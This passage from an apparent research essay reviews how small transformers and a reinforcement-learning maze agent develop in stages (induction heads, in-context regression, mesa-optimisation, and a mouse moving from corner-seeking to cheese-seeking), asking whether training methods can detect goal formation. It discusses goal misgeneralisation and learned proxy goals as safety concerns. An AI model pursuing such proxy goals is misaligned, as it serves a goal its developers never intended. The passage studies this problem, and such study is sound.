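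Two measures changed in the next stage. The first was how much the loss changed when Hoogland and colleagues set the positional embedding, which encodes each token's position in the text, to zero. The loss began to differ from the intact model's at about step 900, so the model had begun to rely on word order. The second was the n-gram score, which is the loss on the last token of ordinary snippets of n tokens divided by the loss on the last token of common phrases of the same length. This score rose greatly for phrases of three and four tokens, which suggests that the model was memorising them.

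### How an induction head works

Neither bigram statistics nor memorised phrases help with a name that the model has never seen. Take the text "Tobin Quill laughed and Tobin", and treat each word as one token. A reader would guess that "Quill" comes next. The model can make the same guess with two attention heads, one in each layer:

1. At position 2, a previous-token head in the first layer attends to the position before it. The model's internal state at "Quill" now includes the information that "Tobin" came just before.
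2. At position 5, where the current token is "Tobin", an induction head in the second layer compares that token with the information stored at earlier positions. Position 2 matches, so the head attends to it.
3. The induction head copies the token at position 2, which raises the probability of "Quill" as the next token.

The two heads must be in different layers, because the first has to store its information before the second can use it. Together they form the induction circuit. If the bigram statistics gave "Quill" a probability of 0.01 and the circuit raised this to 0.5, the loss on that token would fall from 4.6 to 0.7. The circuit would work as well for any other pair of tokens, so it counts as in-context learning, not memorisation.

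Each part of the circuit has its own measure. The previous-token score measures how much of a head's attention goes to the position just before the current one. It rose for two first-layer heads from step 6,500 to step 17,000, a period that spans two stages. The prefix-matching score measures how much attention goes to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, which in the example is the first "Quill". It rose for two second-layer heads between steps 8,500 and 17,000. The in-context learning score, which is the loss late in a text minus the loss early in it, fell in the same period, which means that earlier text was improving the model's later predictions more than before.

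The previous-token stage is one of the stages in which the LLC falls, even though the model is building part of a new circuit. Hoogland and colleagues suggest that the fall may be related to interaction between heads, but they leave the question open.

When the induction circuit began to form also depends on the measure. The heads that would later make up the circuit started to write to and read from the same part of the model's internal state during the phrase stage, before the model's outputs or attention patterns had changed measurably. *Embryology of a Language Model* puts the start of this at around step 2,000. The heads' susceptibilities to repeated pairs also began to grow slowly around then, and grew rapidly from shortly before step 10,000. Most of the change in behaviour came after step 8,500. The stage boundaries therefore mark a fast part of a longer process. If goals form in a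 similar way, behavioural tests would detect them only well after they had begun to form.

### The final stage, and what the LLC curve leaves out

The final stage takes up two thirds of the training steps, but the stage boundaries were set on a logarithmic time scale, where it covers only a threefold increase. Hoogland and colleagues found no significant change during this stage. They acknowledge that their measures may have missed one, and they expect plateaus in the LLC curve to separate only "macroscopic" changes, such as the emergence of in-context learning.

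Researchers could interpret the earlier stages because they already knew about bigrams and induction heads and could measure them. Nobody had a measure for whatever might happen after step 17,000. The same problem would arise with a goal. The curve might correctly show when the goal formed, but researchers who measured only phrases and attention patterns would still report finding nothing.

Other work gives some support to the order in which the structures appeared. Olsson and colleagues had compared finished models of different depths and found that those with no attention layers learned bigram statistics, while those with one layer learned slightly longer patterns. Hoogland and colleagues saw a similar progression within a single training run. However, they present their model as a case study and warn that models with other architectures, data or training settings may develop differently.

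They also acknowledge that the link between complexity and structure is only a correlation so far. The data, the learning algorithm and the architecture could be changing both. Some later research on this model looks more closely at how its parts develop, and some changes the training data to see whether the development changes too.

### How the heads become different

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024), George Wang and colleagues followed individual heads through training in the same two-layer models. The heads' refined LLC curves were similar at first and then diverged, with distinctive shapes for different types of head. By also measuring the loss on particular kinds of data, they could see which heads were specialising. They found that different heads came to handle different patterns in the text, and their leading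 hypothesis is that patterns in the data drive this specialisation. Baker and colleagues later used susceptibilities to separate the induction circuit from a "multigram" circuit, which handles memorised phrases, and to distinguish between types of induction head.

*Embryology of a Language Model* also follows the model through training, but looks at how all 16 heads respond to each token. The researchers took the susceptibility fingerprints of many tokens at four checkpoints and drew maps in which tokens with similar fingerprints lie close together. They coloured each token by its pattern, such as word beginnings, word endings, numbers or induction patterns. An induction pattern here is a pair of tokens that has already occurred in the text, where the second token follows the first at most 5% of the time in general.

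At step 900, tokens of different patterns were mixed together, and a single direction, running from tokens that most heads support to tokens that most heads work against, accounted for 98.8% of the variation between fingerprints. This direction still accounted for 95.2% at the end of training, but by then the tokens had separated by pattern. The clearest separation appeared while the induction heads were forming. Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the second most important direction rose from 2.3% to 6.4% of the variation among induction tokens. This direction contrasts the heads of the induction circuit, which support repeated pairs, with the rest of the network, which tends to work against them.

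The maps also showed an unexpected structure, a "spacing fin" formed by some space tokens that broke away from the rest. These were mostly spaces that came after other spaces, as in indented code, and by the end of training their place in the fin depended on how many spaces came before them. The researchers infer that the model has some way of counting spaces, possibly spread over many heads, but they do not know how it works. The fin had separated from the main body of tokens by step 9,000 and rejoined it at one end by step 17,500. The other end, near the line breaks, attached some time before training finished. This happened within the final stage, where Hoogland and colleagues had found no changes.

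Maps of this kind can distort distances, so *Embryology of a Language Model* relies only on large features. The researchers also checked that the fin stayed separate when they changed the map's settings. The fin's prominence probably also depends on how the tokeniser splits up spaces. Still, four models with different random starts developed very similar maps, even though they used different heads for the same jobs. The fin is encouraging for anyone looking for goals because it shows that researchers can find a structure without first designing a measure for it. But they recognised the fin by reading the tokens in the cluster, and it is less obvious what a goal would look like in a map of tokens.

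### Changing the data to change the development

If patterns in the data drive development, changing the data should change what forms. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, tested this by running the susceptibility calculation in reverse. Susceptibilities normally predict how the parts of a model will respond to a small change in the training data:

dμ = χ dh.

Here dh lists the change in weight of each training token, dμ lists the resulting changes in the quantities measured for each part, and χ is the table of susceptibilities. To get a desired change in the parts, one solves for the data:

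dh = χ† dμ,

where χ† is the pseudo-inverse of χ, which gives the smallest change in the data that has the desired effect, as long as such a change exists. Some changes cannot be reached by reweighting the available data at all. The formula is also only exact for very small changes.

To target the induction circuit, Wang and Murfet used the direction in the fingerprints that contrasts this circuit with the rest of the model. In the data, this direction corresponds largely to repeated pairs. They retrained the model from the start with these tokens counted zero, one, two or four times as much as usual in the loss, training four models for each setting. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost entirely failed to form. With weights of two and four, the heads formed earlier and had higher prefix-matching scores. Models trained in the usual way typically had one induction head and sometimes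 two, while those with a weight of four often had three.

This is causal evidence about the role of the data, since the researchers changed the weight of certain tokens and a circuit did not form. Perhaps unsurprisingly, a model does not learn to copy repeated pairs when it gets no credit for predicting them. The more useful result is that the susceptibilities correctly identified the tokens. The experiment does not show whether complexity also has a causal role.

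A second experiment by Wang and Murfet comes closer to that question. As in the CoinRun problem, two solutions do equally well in training. They trained small transformers to judge whether a sequence of brackets is correctly nested, as "(())" is. The training data left out sequences like "())(", which have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but are wrongly nested. A model could get every training example right either by checking the nesting or by comparing the two counts. On the missing sequences, a model that checks the nesting scores close to 1, and one that compares the counts scores close to 0.

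If both solutions have zero loss, the free energy formula predicts that the one with the lower LLC is favored. Wang and Murfet used 30 trained models, some closer to one rule and some to the other, to find which kinds of sequence would raise one solution's complexity more than the other's. They then added such sequences to the training data and trained 100 models on each version of the data. All the added sequences had unequal counts, so both rules gave the same answer on them.

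| Training data | What happened to the LLC | Mean score on the missing sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Original | (baseline) | 0.310 |
| With added "almost nested" sequences, such as "(())))" | Rose for nesting, hardly changed for counting | 0.004 |
| With added "almost equal" sequences, such as "))))((" | Fell for both, and more for nesting | 0.497 |

With the "almost nested" sequences, all 100 models learned to count. The "almost equal" sequences pushed more models towards checking the nesting. Wang and Murfet had intended this, but they had expected it to happen through a rise in the LLC of the counting solution. Instead, the LLC of both solutions fell. The change in the data may have been too large for the formula to remain accurate.

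In the argument about simple, wrong goals, more data of the same kind cannot help if no example distinguishes the two solutions. The bracket experiment suggests that a different mix of data can help even then, because it can change how complex each solution is. In both versions of the experiment, the solution that became simpler relative to the other also became more common. But the added sequences may have affected training in other ways, such as by changing the early gradients before either rule had formed, so the change in complexity may not explain the result. Measuring complexity this way also requires trained models of both kinds, and a developer worried about a wrong goal may not have a model with the right one.

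*Patterning in Practice* (2026) uses the same procedure to try to remove a bias from a reward model, a network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. The researchers set a target in which the model does worse on an easy set of comparisons and better on a hard one, then compute a new weight for each training pair and retrain. Developers use reward models to train assistants, so this work is more relevant to goals than work on text prediction, but the procedure still changes how a network scores answers rather than what an agent pursues.

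### Larger models

The evidence from larger language models comes from networks that had finished training. *Towards Spectroscopy* identified 510 clusters of tokens in Pythia-14M, including words for logical implication such as "thus" and "therefore", opening brackets in multiple-choice questions, and commas in lists of email addresses. Some clusters were linked to one another, such as those involved in web-page markup. As a check, the researchers compared the clusters with features found by sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal activity into separate components. Half the clusters had a match among the features of a somewhat larger model, Pythia-70M.

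The researchers then tested whether the same clusters stayed coherent in larger Pythia models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters. They measured each cluster's conductance, which is roughly the number of links from its tokens to tokens outside it, divided by all the links its tokens have. A low value means the cluster is well separated. The clusters stayed coherent, so they are unlikely to be an accident of the small model's size.

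This test looks in the larger models for clusters found in the smallest one, so it would miss a structure that exists only in the larger models. A goal, if there is one, seems more likely to be that kind of structure. The researchers also did not track the models during training, so the results don't show whether a model with 1.4 billion parameters goes through the same five stages.

### Whether any of these structures is a goal

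Nobody seems to have run the four tests from the previous section on these models, so the answer has to come from what is known about how the structures work. The induction circuit is the best candidate because it is the best understood and behaves the same way across very different texts.

The convergence test hardly applies during training, because the text is fixed and the model's predictions have no effect on what comes next. When a model generates text, however, each token it produces becomes part of its input, so an induction head could keep a repetition going. This might look like steering towards repeated text, but the head responds to whatever token it is given and has no outcome to return to after a disturbance. If someone changed the last word of the example from "Tobin" to "laughed", the head would attend to "and", which followed "laughed" before, and would make "and" more likely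 instead of bringing the text back to "Quill".

Attributing a goal to the circuit doesn't help predict its behaviour either. The rule "find the last time this token occurred and copy what came next" already describes what an idealised induction head does, including in texts it has never seen. Saying that the model as a whole aims to predict text accurately is no more informative than saying that the mouse that always goes right is after cheese, because any well-trained predictor fits that description on its training data. One could test whether the model aims at accurate prediction or just follows the copying rule by giving it texts in which repeated pairs are misleading and seeing whether it stops copying.

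Editing is the test that the circuit comes closest to passing. If someone altered the information stored at "Quill" so that a different word appeared to have come before it, the induction head should no longer find a match there, and the prediction should change. Such an edit could therefore redirect the model's output, but only by changing which token it copies. The stored information describes the text so far, and nothing known about the circuit suggests that it also represents a result to bring about. The reweighting experiment is not an edit of this kind, because it prevented the circuit from forming rather than redirecting a finished one.

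An induction head does carry out a kind of search, which is relevant to the comparison test. It compares the current token with the information stored at every earlier position and attends most to the best match. But it searches its input rather than possible outputs or plans, and it ranks positions by how well they match rather than by an objective. It does not compare the consequences of predicting different tokens.

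The other structures are further from being goals. Bigram statistics and memorised phrases are fixed associations between tokens, and the apparent space-counting tracks a feature of the text. The bracket models, like the CoinRun agent, could learn either an intended or an unintended solution, but each solution is a rule for giving a single answer. None of these structures has been shown to steer towards an outcome.

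## Stages in in-context regression: from a task prior to specialised prediction

The smaller of the two transformers that Hoogland and colleagues trained predicts numbers instead of text. Each input contains a few example pairs that follow a hidden linear rule, and the model has to predict the next output. Given the pairs (1, 2.1), (2, 3.9) and (−1, −2.0), the rule is roughly "multiply by 2", so for an input of 3 the model should predict a number near 6. Researchers can compare the model with the best possible predictor for this task because statisticians know its exact formula, which nobody can write down for English text.

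In the experiment, each input x consists of four numbers. For every sequence, a program draws four hidden numbers t, called the task, from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. It then draws eight inputs from the same distribution and computes their outputs as

y = t · x + noise,

where the noise has variance 0.125. The model predicts each output from its input and the pairs that came before it, and the loss is the squared error averaged over the eight positions. Training lasted 500,000 steps, each with 256 new sequences and new tasks, so the model could not succeed by memorising tasks. Unlike the language model, it includes MLP layers.

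| Stage | Training steps | Change in behaviour | Change inside the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task prior | 0–1,000 | Predicts the same way whatever the examples | None reported |
| In-context learning | 1,000–40,000 | Uses the examples | Near the end, some attention heads settle on fixed positions |
| Growing fragility | 40,000–126,000 | Gets worse on unusually large inputs | Many weights in the last normalisation layer go to zero |
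| Growing fragility, continued | 126,000–320,000 | The same | The collapse spreads to earlier layers |
| Final stage | 320,000–500,000 | Nothing found | Nothing found |

### From the average task to the examples

A model that ignores the examples does best by multiplying the input by the average task. Here the average is zero, so such a model should always predict zero. Shortly after step 1,000, the mean square of the model's predictions fell to about 0.1, compared with about 4.1 for the true outputs.

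A model might predict zero without having learned anything about the tasks, so Hoogland and colleagues also looked at other models, each trained on a fixed list of tasks whose average was not exactly zero. At their closest, these models' predictions were nearer to the average-task prediction than to zero. They therefore call the stage "learning the task prior", where the prior is what a predictor assumes about the task before it sees any examples. This stage resembles the language model's word-pair stage, which also came before any use of the wider context.

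In the second stage the model begins to use the examples. Without noise, four examples would be enough to work out four hidden numbers, and further examples help average out the noise. Hoogland and colleagues measured these two kinds of improvement separately and found that the two developed at different times. When the model first got better at the early positions in a sequence, it temporarily got worse at the later ones. The benefit of examples five to eight levelled off around step 23,000, while the benefit of the first four kept growing until the end of training. All of these changes fall within a single stage on the LLC curve.

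Over the next two stages, the model continued to improve on typical sequences but got worse when the inputs had more than about three times their usual variance. Its predictions on unusually large tasks kept improving. The LLC fell sharply over the same period.

Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that the fall may come from the normalisation layers, which rescale the model's internal values and multiply each one by a learned weight. When such a weight reaches zero, the parameters that would have used that value no longer add to the LLC. By the end, the model read its prediction from a handful of its internal dimensions. Training included no weight decay or other explicit pressure towards small weights, so the simplification came from the training process itself. The explanation strictly requires weights of exactly zero, and other changes may have contributed to the fall.

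### Ridge regression and the specialised rule

That model was trained on new tasks throughout. In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when all the training sequences come from a fixed list of M tasks. They trained two-layer transformers with 2.65 million parameters on lists of different lengths, from one task to 32,768, and trained another on an unlimited supply of tasks. Each input had eight numbers, each sequence had 16 pairs, and the noise variance was again 0.125. Each longer list contained all the shorter ones, so every model was trained on the first task and could be compared on it.

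Two predictors matter here. The first is ridge regression, which is the best predictor if tasks can be anything that the Gaussian distribution produces. If X holds the inputs seen so far, one per row, Y holds their outputs, and σ² is the noise variance, the ridge estimate of the task is

t̂ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹ XᵀY.

This is ordinary least squares with an added term, σ²I, that pulls the estimate towards zero when there are few examples. The second predictor is the best one if the task must be on the list t₁, …, t_M. It averages the listed tasks, giving more weight to those that fit the examples:

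t̂ = Σ w_m t_m / Σ w_m, where w_m = exp(−Σ (y_j − t_m · x_j)² / 2σ²).

The literature calls it dMMSE, for discrete minimum mean squared error, but "the specialised rule" describes it better.

A one-dimensional example, where each task is just a slope, shows the difference. Suppose the training list contains only the slopes +1 and −1, the noise variance is 0.25, and the model has seen one example, x = 1 and y = 0.6. Ridge regression with a unit Gaussian prior estimates a slope of 0.6/(1 + 0.25) = 0.48. Under the specialised rule, the slope +1 has an error of 0.4 and a weight of exp(−0.16/0.5) ≈ 0.726, while −1 has an error of 1.6 and a weight of exp(−2.56/0.5) ≈ 0.006. The weighted average of the two slopes is about 0.98.

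Which estimate is better depends on where the tasks come from. The table gives the mean squared error of the estimated slope after one example at x = 1.

| Predictor | Tasks from the training list | New tasks from the unit Gaussian |
|---|---|---|
| Average task (always 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ridge regression | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Specialised rule | 0.07 | 0.43 |

A model that moved down the rows during training would improve on the training tasks at every step, but on new tasks it would improve at first and then get worse.

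### How the models moved between the two rules

Carroll and colleagues found this pattern at intermediate list lengths. For lists of 16 to 128 tasks, the loss on new tasks fell towards that of ridge regression and then rose to that of the specialised rule. Models trained on very short lists went directly to the specialised rule. Those trained on 362 tasks or more went to ridge regression and stayed there until training ended, and those trained on 182 or 256 tasks finished between the two.

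To check that the models had approached ridge regression on the way to the specialised rule, Carroll and colleagues recorded the predictions of every checkpoint of every model on 512 sequences from the shared task. They then used principal component analysis to find the main directions in which these predictions varied. The second direction corresponded to the difference between the two rules, although neither rule had been part of the analysis. When plotted along the first two directions, the paths of the intermediate models bent towards ridge regression before turning to the specialised rule. These two directions account for only 27.5% of the variation, so the plot leaves out much of how the predictions differed.

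The shift also appears in other settings. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) found that more varied training tasks move transformers from memorising to generalising predictions, both in regression and in a task about drawing balls from urns. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) used sequences generated by 8 to 1,024 tables of transition probabilities. At almost any point in training, one of four predictors described the model well. Two of these memorise and two generalise, and the attention patterns supported this classification. The shift is not visible in the training loss. In *Solvable dynamical model of in-context learning* (2026), which studies a model simple enough to analyse exactly, the training loss fell steadily regardless of how varied the tasks were, while the test loss could behave quite differently.

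### Two explanations of the shift

Carroll and colleagues explain the shift with the free energy formula. The ridge solution does not depend on the list, so its complexity should stay the same as M grows. The specialised solution must store the list, so its complexity should increase with M, while its advantage in loss shrinks because a long list of Gaussian tasks looks increasingly like the Gaussian itself. With a short list, the specialised solution is both simpler and more accurate, so training should go straight to it. With a list of intermediate length, it is more accurate but more complex, so the formula favours ridge regression at first and the specialised solution later.

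Their measurements mostly agree with this explanation. The LLC of models that ended at the specialised rule rose with M, and it passed the LLC of the ridge models at about the list length where the temporary ridge behaviour began. However, it stopped rising above M = 32, which the explanation does not predict. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the models may not have fully learned the specialised rule at those lengths. The formula also implies that the specialised rule should always replace ridge regression eventually, but for long lists this did not happen during training. The evidence is also limited because they estimated the LLC only for finished models, using models trained on much longer lists to represent the ridge solution that an intermediate model passes through.

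In the argument about wrong goals, a network learns a simple, wrong solution early and might later replace it with the intended one. In-context regression also starts with the simpler solution, but that solution works on new tasks, and further training replaces it with one that does not. So an early stage is not always the one to worry about.

Turnbull and Simon (2026), in *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, explain the same sequence without two competing solutions. They studied kernel regression, which fits a combination of fixed features to the data and cannot develop new internal structure. As the amount of data grew, it went through the same three phases: it predicted from the average task, then generalised to new tasks, and finally memorised the training tasks.

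The example with slopes +1 and −1 shows why. For one observation at x = 1, the specialised rule simplifies to tanh(4y), a curve that is steep near zero and flattens out at +1 and −1. Among rules that multiply y by a constant, 0.8y does best on the two training slopes, and this is exactly ridge regression. A learner that fits the straight-line part of the curve first and its bends later will therefore use ridge regression for a while. Turnbull and Simon show that kernel regression learns in roughly this order, and they describe the generalising solution as "really just underfitting the memorizing solution".

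The best straight line depends only on the mean and variance of the training slopes, and +1 and −1 have the same mean and variance as the unit Gaussian. The bends depend on finer statistics of the slopes. Turnbull and Simon used this to predict how transformers, which do develop internal structure, would behave. They trained 12-layer transformers, always on 256 tasks, and adjusted the tasks to reduce or remove the fourth cumulant, which measures one way in which a distribution departs from a Gaussian. With unadjusted tasks, the models went on to memorise them. With the fourth cumulant reduced to 30% of its usual size, they began to memorise later, and with it removed they kept generalising throughout training. In another experiment, a network with fixed features learned to handle new three-dimensional tasks almost perfectly from only four training tasks, chosen to have the right mean and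 variance.

This explanation may be compatible with the one based on complexity, since a straight line is also the simpler rule. Turnbull and Simon did not measure the LLC, and their theory covers only linear regression with Gaussian inputs. But the explanation still weakens the inference that each stage in behaviour builds a new mechanism, because a network can appear to switch from one algorithm to another while steadily filling in the details of a single function.

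### Why the changes are closer to beliefs than to goals

Ridge regression and the specialised rule have the same aim, if they can be said to have one. Each minimises the expected squared error, and they differ only in the assumed distribution of tasks. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) likewise describes the memorising and generalising predictors as the best Bayesian predictors under two different priors. The first stage fits the same description, because a Bayesian with a prior and no evidence would predict from the average task. Even the fragility on large inputs could be described as an assumption that inputs will have their usual size.

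The specialised rule allows only two possible slopes and settles on the one that fits the examples better. Suppose the true slope is 0.5, and ten examples at x = 1 have outputs that average 0.5. Ridge regression estimates a slope of 0.49. The specialised rule estimates 1.00, and more examples of the same kind increase the probability it assigns to that slope. The rule does nothing to make the slope 1, though an observer might say that it wants the slope to be 1.

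One objection is that behaviour alone cannot separate beliefs from goals. A predictor with a Gaussian prior would also answer 0.98 if it had a suitable preference for answers near +1 or −1. A preference could explain any single answer this way, and with enough freedom in choosing it, could explain all of them, but we would have to invent one for each list of training tasks. The explanation in terms of assumptions has no such freedom, because it uses the actual training tasks, noise and loss to give an exact prediction for every sequence. The finished models with short lists matched those predictions closely, though Carroll and colleagues checked this mainly on sequences like those in training.

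### Whether the models run an internal optimisation

*Context Collapse* (2026) distinguishes two interpretations of in-context learning. A transformer may be carrying out Bayesian inference implicitly, as in the account above, or it may be imitating gradient descent as it processes its input. The second interpretation more strongly challenges the claim that these models have no goals, because gradient descent is a form of optimisation.

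von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023), in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, make the case for it. Their argument starts from the fact that one attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent on the examples in its input. In the one-dimensional case:

1. Begin with a slope of w = 0 and measure its error on the examples as ½ Σ (y_i − w x_i)².
2. The gradient of this error at w = 0 is −Σ x_i y_i. A step with learning rate η therefore moves the slope to η Σ x_i y_i.
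3. For a new input x, the updated slope predicts η Σ y_i (x_i x).

An attention layer without the usual softmax function computes the last expression. It compares the new input with each earlier one, multiplies the earlier output by the result, and adds up the products. The network's weights do not change, and the slope exists only in its internal values while it processes that input.

To see whether trained networks do this, von Oswald and colleagues trained transformers to predict sequences in which a hidden rule produces each state from the one before. Networks with one linear attention layer learned the one-step algorithm almost exactly, as both their weights and their predictions showed. The researchers could compress each head of a six-layer linear network from 3,200 parameters to 16, but they found the resulting formula difficult to interpret as an optimiser. They therefore used probes,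 which could predict the next state from the network's internal values more accurately at each successive layer, as one would expect if every layer improved the estimate. In standard transformers with three and seven layers, the error fell with input length almost exactly as it did for three and seven steps of their multi-step algorithm, which they had tuned for performance rather than to imitate the networks.

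The first layer of these networks combines each observation with the one before it, as the first half of the induction circuit does. The later layers seem to fit a rule to all the pairs at once, whereas an induction head copies what followed the closest match. Von Oswald and colleagues call the mechanism a mesa-optimiser, a term from *Risks from Learned Optimization*.

They also report a failure that looks a little like goal misgeneralisation. When they gave the trained networks ordinary regression problems, the networks still paired every item with the next one, so they matched each input with its output but also each output with the following, unrelated input. Their predictions improved with more examples but were worse than they could have been, because the networks were also fitting the unrelated pairs. The networks had carried over a procedure from training to a situation where its objective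 was no longer the right one. Extra training of the prompt reduced the error.

Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, extended the case to networks closer to those in use by studying classification and keeping the softmax function. They proved that one such attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent in a richer space of functions, with a step size that adapts to the input. The predictions of the layers they trained closely matched the algorithm's on individual inputs.

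Some evidence goes against this reading. *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers* (2024) proves that training leads to one step of gradient descent under a certain condition on the data, but that in general the trained transformer will not perform plain gradient descent on the least-squares problem. This does not rule out modified versions of gradient descent, which the deeper networks of von Oswald and colleagues seem to use. *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work on adversarial attacks, which are changes to the examples designed to mislead a particular predictor. Attacks that worked on a transformer often failed on classical learning algorithms, and vice versa. If the transformer ran the same algorithm, we would expect the attacks to transfer. But attacks also transferred poorly between transformers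 that differed only in their random seed, so they may depend on small differences between networks that otherwise work alike.

A more basic difficulty is that different procedures can give the same output. In the earlier example, one step of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.8 gives a slope of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. Ridge regression gives the same estimate, and so does multiplying y by 0.8, so the result can be described as optimisation, Bayesian inference or a fixed formula. Turnbull and Simon's kernel machines strengthen this point, since they learn to predict on new tasks even though their features are fixed before training starts. The layer-by-layer improvement in deeper networks is better evidence of optimisation, because a single formula would not lead us to expect it. Altering the estimate at one layer and checking whether later layers correct it would be a stronger test.

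If the networks do run an internal optimisation, its objective would be to fit the data already in the input, and it would compare candidate rules for describing that data. This might pass the comparison test in a limited way, at least in deep networks that improve their estimate over several steps. But the network does not compare the effects that its predictions might have, and in these tasks the predictions have none. It optimises a description of how the sequence works, which again is closer to a belief than to a goal. The mispaired examples support this reading, since the mistake was about which numbers belonged together. Von Oswald and colleagues' result is still relevant to goals, because if gradient descent can build a procedure that minimises one kind of error, it might build one that minimises something else.

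### What the absence of goals in prediction models shows

None of the stages found in the language model or the regression models looks like the formation of a goal. We would expect this from models that learn from fixed data and get no reward for bringing about an outcome, so it doesn't show that the method cannot detect goals or that goals do not form in stages.

The result can tell us little about the method, as some made-up numbers illustrate. Suppose you think the method is as likely as not to be able to detect the formation of a goal, and you give a small prediction model a 2% chance of forming one. The method will find no goal 98% of the time if it works and 100% of the time if it does not. A negative result should therefore lower your probability that the method works from 50% to about 49.5%. If the network had a 90% chance of forming a goal, the same result would lower that probability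 from 50% to about 9%.

The record counts against the idea that any network trained to predict will develop goals, but only weakly, because the models were small and both had a long final stage in which Hoogland and colleagues found nothing. The method also has not produced false alarms. If researchers had found apparently goal-like stages in models that only predict numbers, a similar stage in another network would be much weaker evidence of goals.

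To test whether the method can detect a goal, researchers need a different kind of network, one that acts on its surroundings and that behavioural tests show is working towards an outcome. It also helps if the network switches to a different outcome during training, because researchers can then check whether the LLC changes at the same time.

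## Stages in a reinforcement-learning agent: from the corner to the cheese

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a grid. The mouse first learns to head for the top-left corner, where the cheese often is, and later learns to go to the cheese wherever it is. Elliott and colleagues first had to extend the theory from prediction to reward, and then tracked the LLC through both changes in behaviour.

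### From loss to regret

An agent that learns from reward has no correct answers to predict, so it has no loss in the earlier sense. What takes its place is the regret, the gap between the reward a policy earns on average and the most it could earn:

G(w) = R_max − R(w).

In the cheese task, a mouse that reaches the cheese on move T earns γ^(T−1), where γ is the discount rate, a number slightly below 1, and a mouse that never reaches it earns nothing. With γ = 0.98, a mouse that starts ten moves away can earn at most 0.98⁹ = 0.834. If it takes 14 moves, it earns 0.769, so its regret, the shortfall from that maximum, is 0.065. If it never reaches the cheese, its regret is 0.834.

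Bayesian learning also requires a rule for how far each episode should shift the probabilities. Elliott and colleagues take one from control theory, where a cost c corresponds to a probability proportional to e^(−c). They use regret as the cost, so the posterior probability of a parameter setting w after n episodes is proportional to its prior probability times exp(−nG_n(w)), where G_n(w) is the regret of w estimated from those episodes.

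This estimate has to deal with a problem that text prediction does not have. The agent's actions determine what it sees, so episodes that one policy produced are not typical of what another policy would experience. The standard remedy is to reweight them. If a candidate policy is twice as likely as the original one to take the actions in an episode, that episode counts twice:

G_n(w) = (1/n) Σ [q_w(τ_i) / q_i(τ_i)] g(τ_i).

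Here τ_i is the i-th episode, g(τ_i) is its regret, q_w(τ_i) is its probability under the candidate policy, and q_i(τ_i) is its probability under the policy that produced it. Both probabilities include the same factor from the environment, which cancels and leaves only the action probabilities.

Elliott and colleagues prove that the free energy formula keeps its form after these changes:

F ≈ nG_n + λ log n,

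where λ is now the LLC of the regret.

### What the theorem requires

The main condition is that no possible episode earns more than the best policy earns on average from the same starting point. This holds if every action has a fixed effect and the network can represent an optimal policy. With fixed effects, some policy could repeat any given episode every time, so the best policy earns at least as much as that episode. The condition can fail when outcomes depend on chance. If the only option is a gamble with a reward of 1 or 0 at equal probability, the best average is 0.5, and an episode with a reward of 1 has a regret of −0.5. Edmund Lau found an error in the original version of this condition, and the current paper corrects it. The cheese task satisfies the condition, but many realistic tasks would not, and Elliott and colleagues expect that going much further will take new techniques.

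Another condition limits how much the estimated regret can fluctuate near a solution. It follows from the main condition at the best solutions, but must be verified separately at solutions that are only locally best, as corner-seeking would be. The version of the formula that uses the true regret does not need this condition, and the paper's LLC estimates are meant for that version.

Corner-seeking may not even be a local optimum. When the cheese is directly below the mouse, a corner-seeking policy moves up or left and gets no reward. If it moved down 1% of the time, its average reward from that position would be about 0.01, so a small change in the policy lowers the regret. But a network that almost never moves down gets very little gradient from such positions, so training could stay near this policy for a long time even if it isn't a minimum.

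The theorem also assumes that the policy is a particularly smooth function of the parameters. The network in the experiment uses ReLU, which has a kink at zero, so the theorem does not strictly cover it. Elliott and colleagues describe the relation between their Bayesian learner and actual training as an open problem. They use the theory only to predict, qualitatively, that the regret should stay level for long stretches and then drop suddenly, and that the LLC should rise at each drop.

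### The cheese-in-the-corner environment

The environment comes from research on goal misgeneralisation. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues put a mouse in a maze where the cheese is usually in the top-left corner. They call "go to the corner" a proxy goal, because it favours much the same behaviour as the true goal in most training levels. With standard training, their agents went to the corner rather than the cheese unless about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. Methods in which an adversary picks levels where the agent's regret is high were more successful, since the two goals tend to favour different behaviour in those levels. All the methods of this kind they tested worked when only 1% of the original levels had the cheese elsewhere.

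Elliott and colleagues simplified the maze to a grid of 11 by 11 cells with walls only around the edge. The mouse starts in a random cell and can move up, down, left or right. If it runs into the edge, it stays where it is. An episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or runs out of time. The cheese is in a random cell with probability α, the mixing parameter, and otherwise in the top-left corner. A higher α therefore means that the goals of reaching the cheese and reaching the corner more often lead to different cells.

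The network takes the whole grid as input. It has 15 convolutional layers, which are common in image recognition, followed by a small feedforward network. It has no memory, so each action depends only on the current positions of the mouse and the cheese. Elliott and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that lets the agent play and then makes each action more likely in proportion to the discounted reward that followed it. Every update used 9,600 copies of the environment running in parallel, and a training run lasted 8,138 updates. The mouse and cheese can be arranged in only 14,520 ways, which is few enough to calculate the regret of any checkpoint exactly.

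### The three stages

The network starts out moving at random. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, it then typically goes through three stages:

- **Up or left.** The mouse moves up half the time and left half the time, wherever it and the cheese are.
- **Corner.** The mouse takes a shortest path to the top-left corner, and passes through the cheese if the cheese is on such a path.
- **Cheese.** The mouse takes a shortest path to the cheese, wherever it is.

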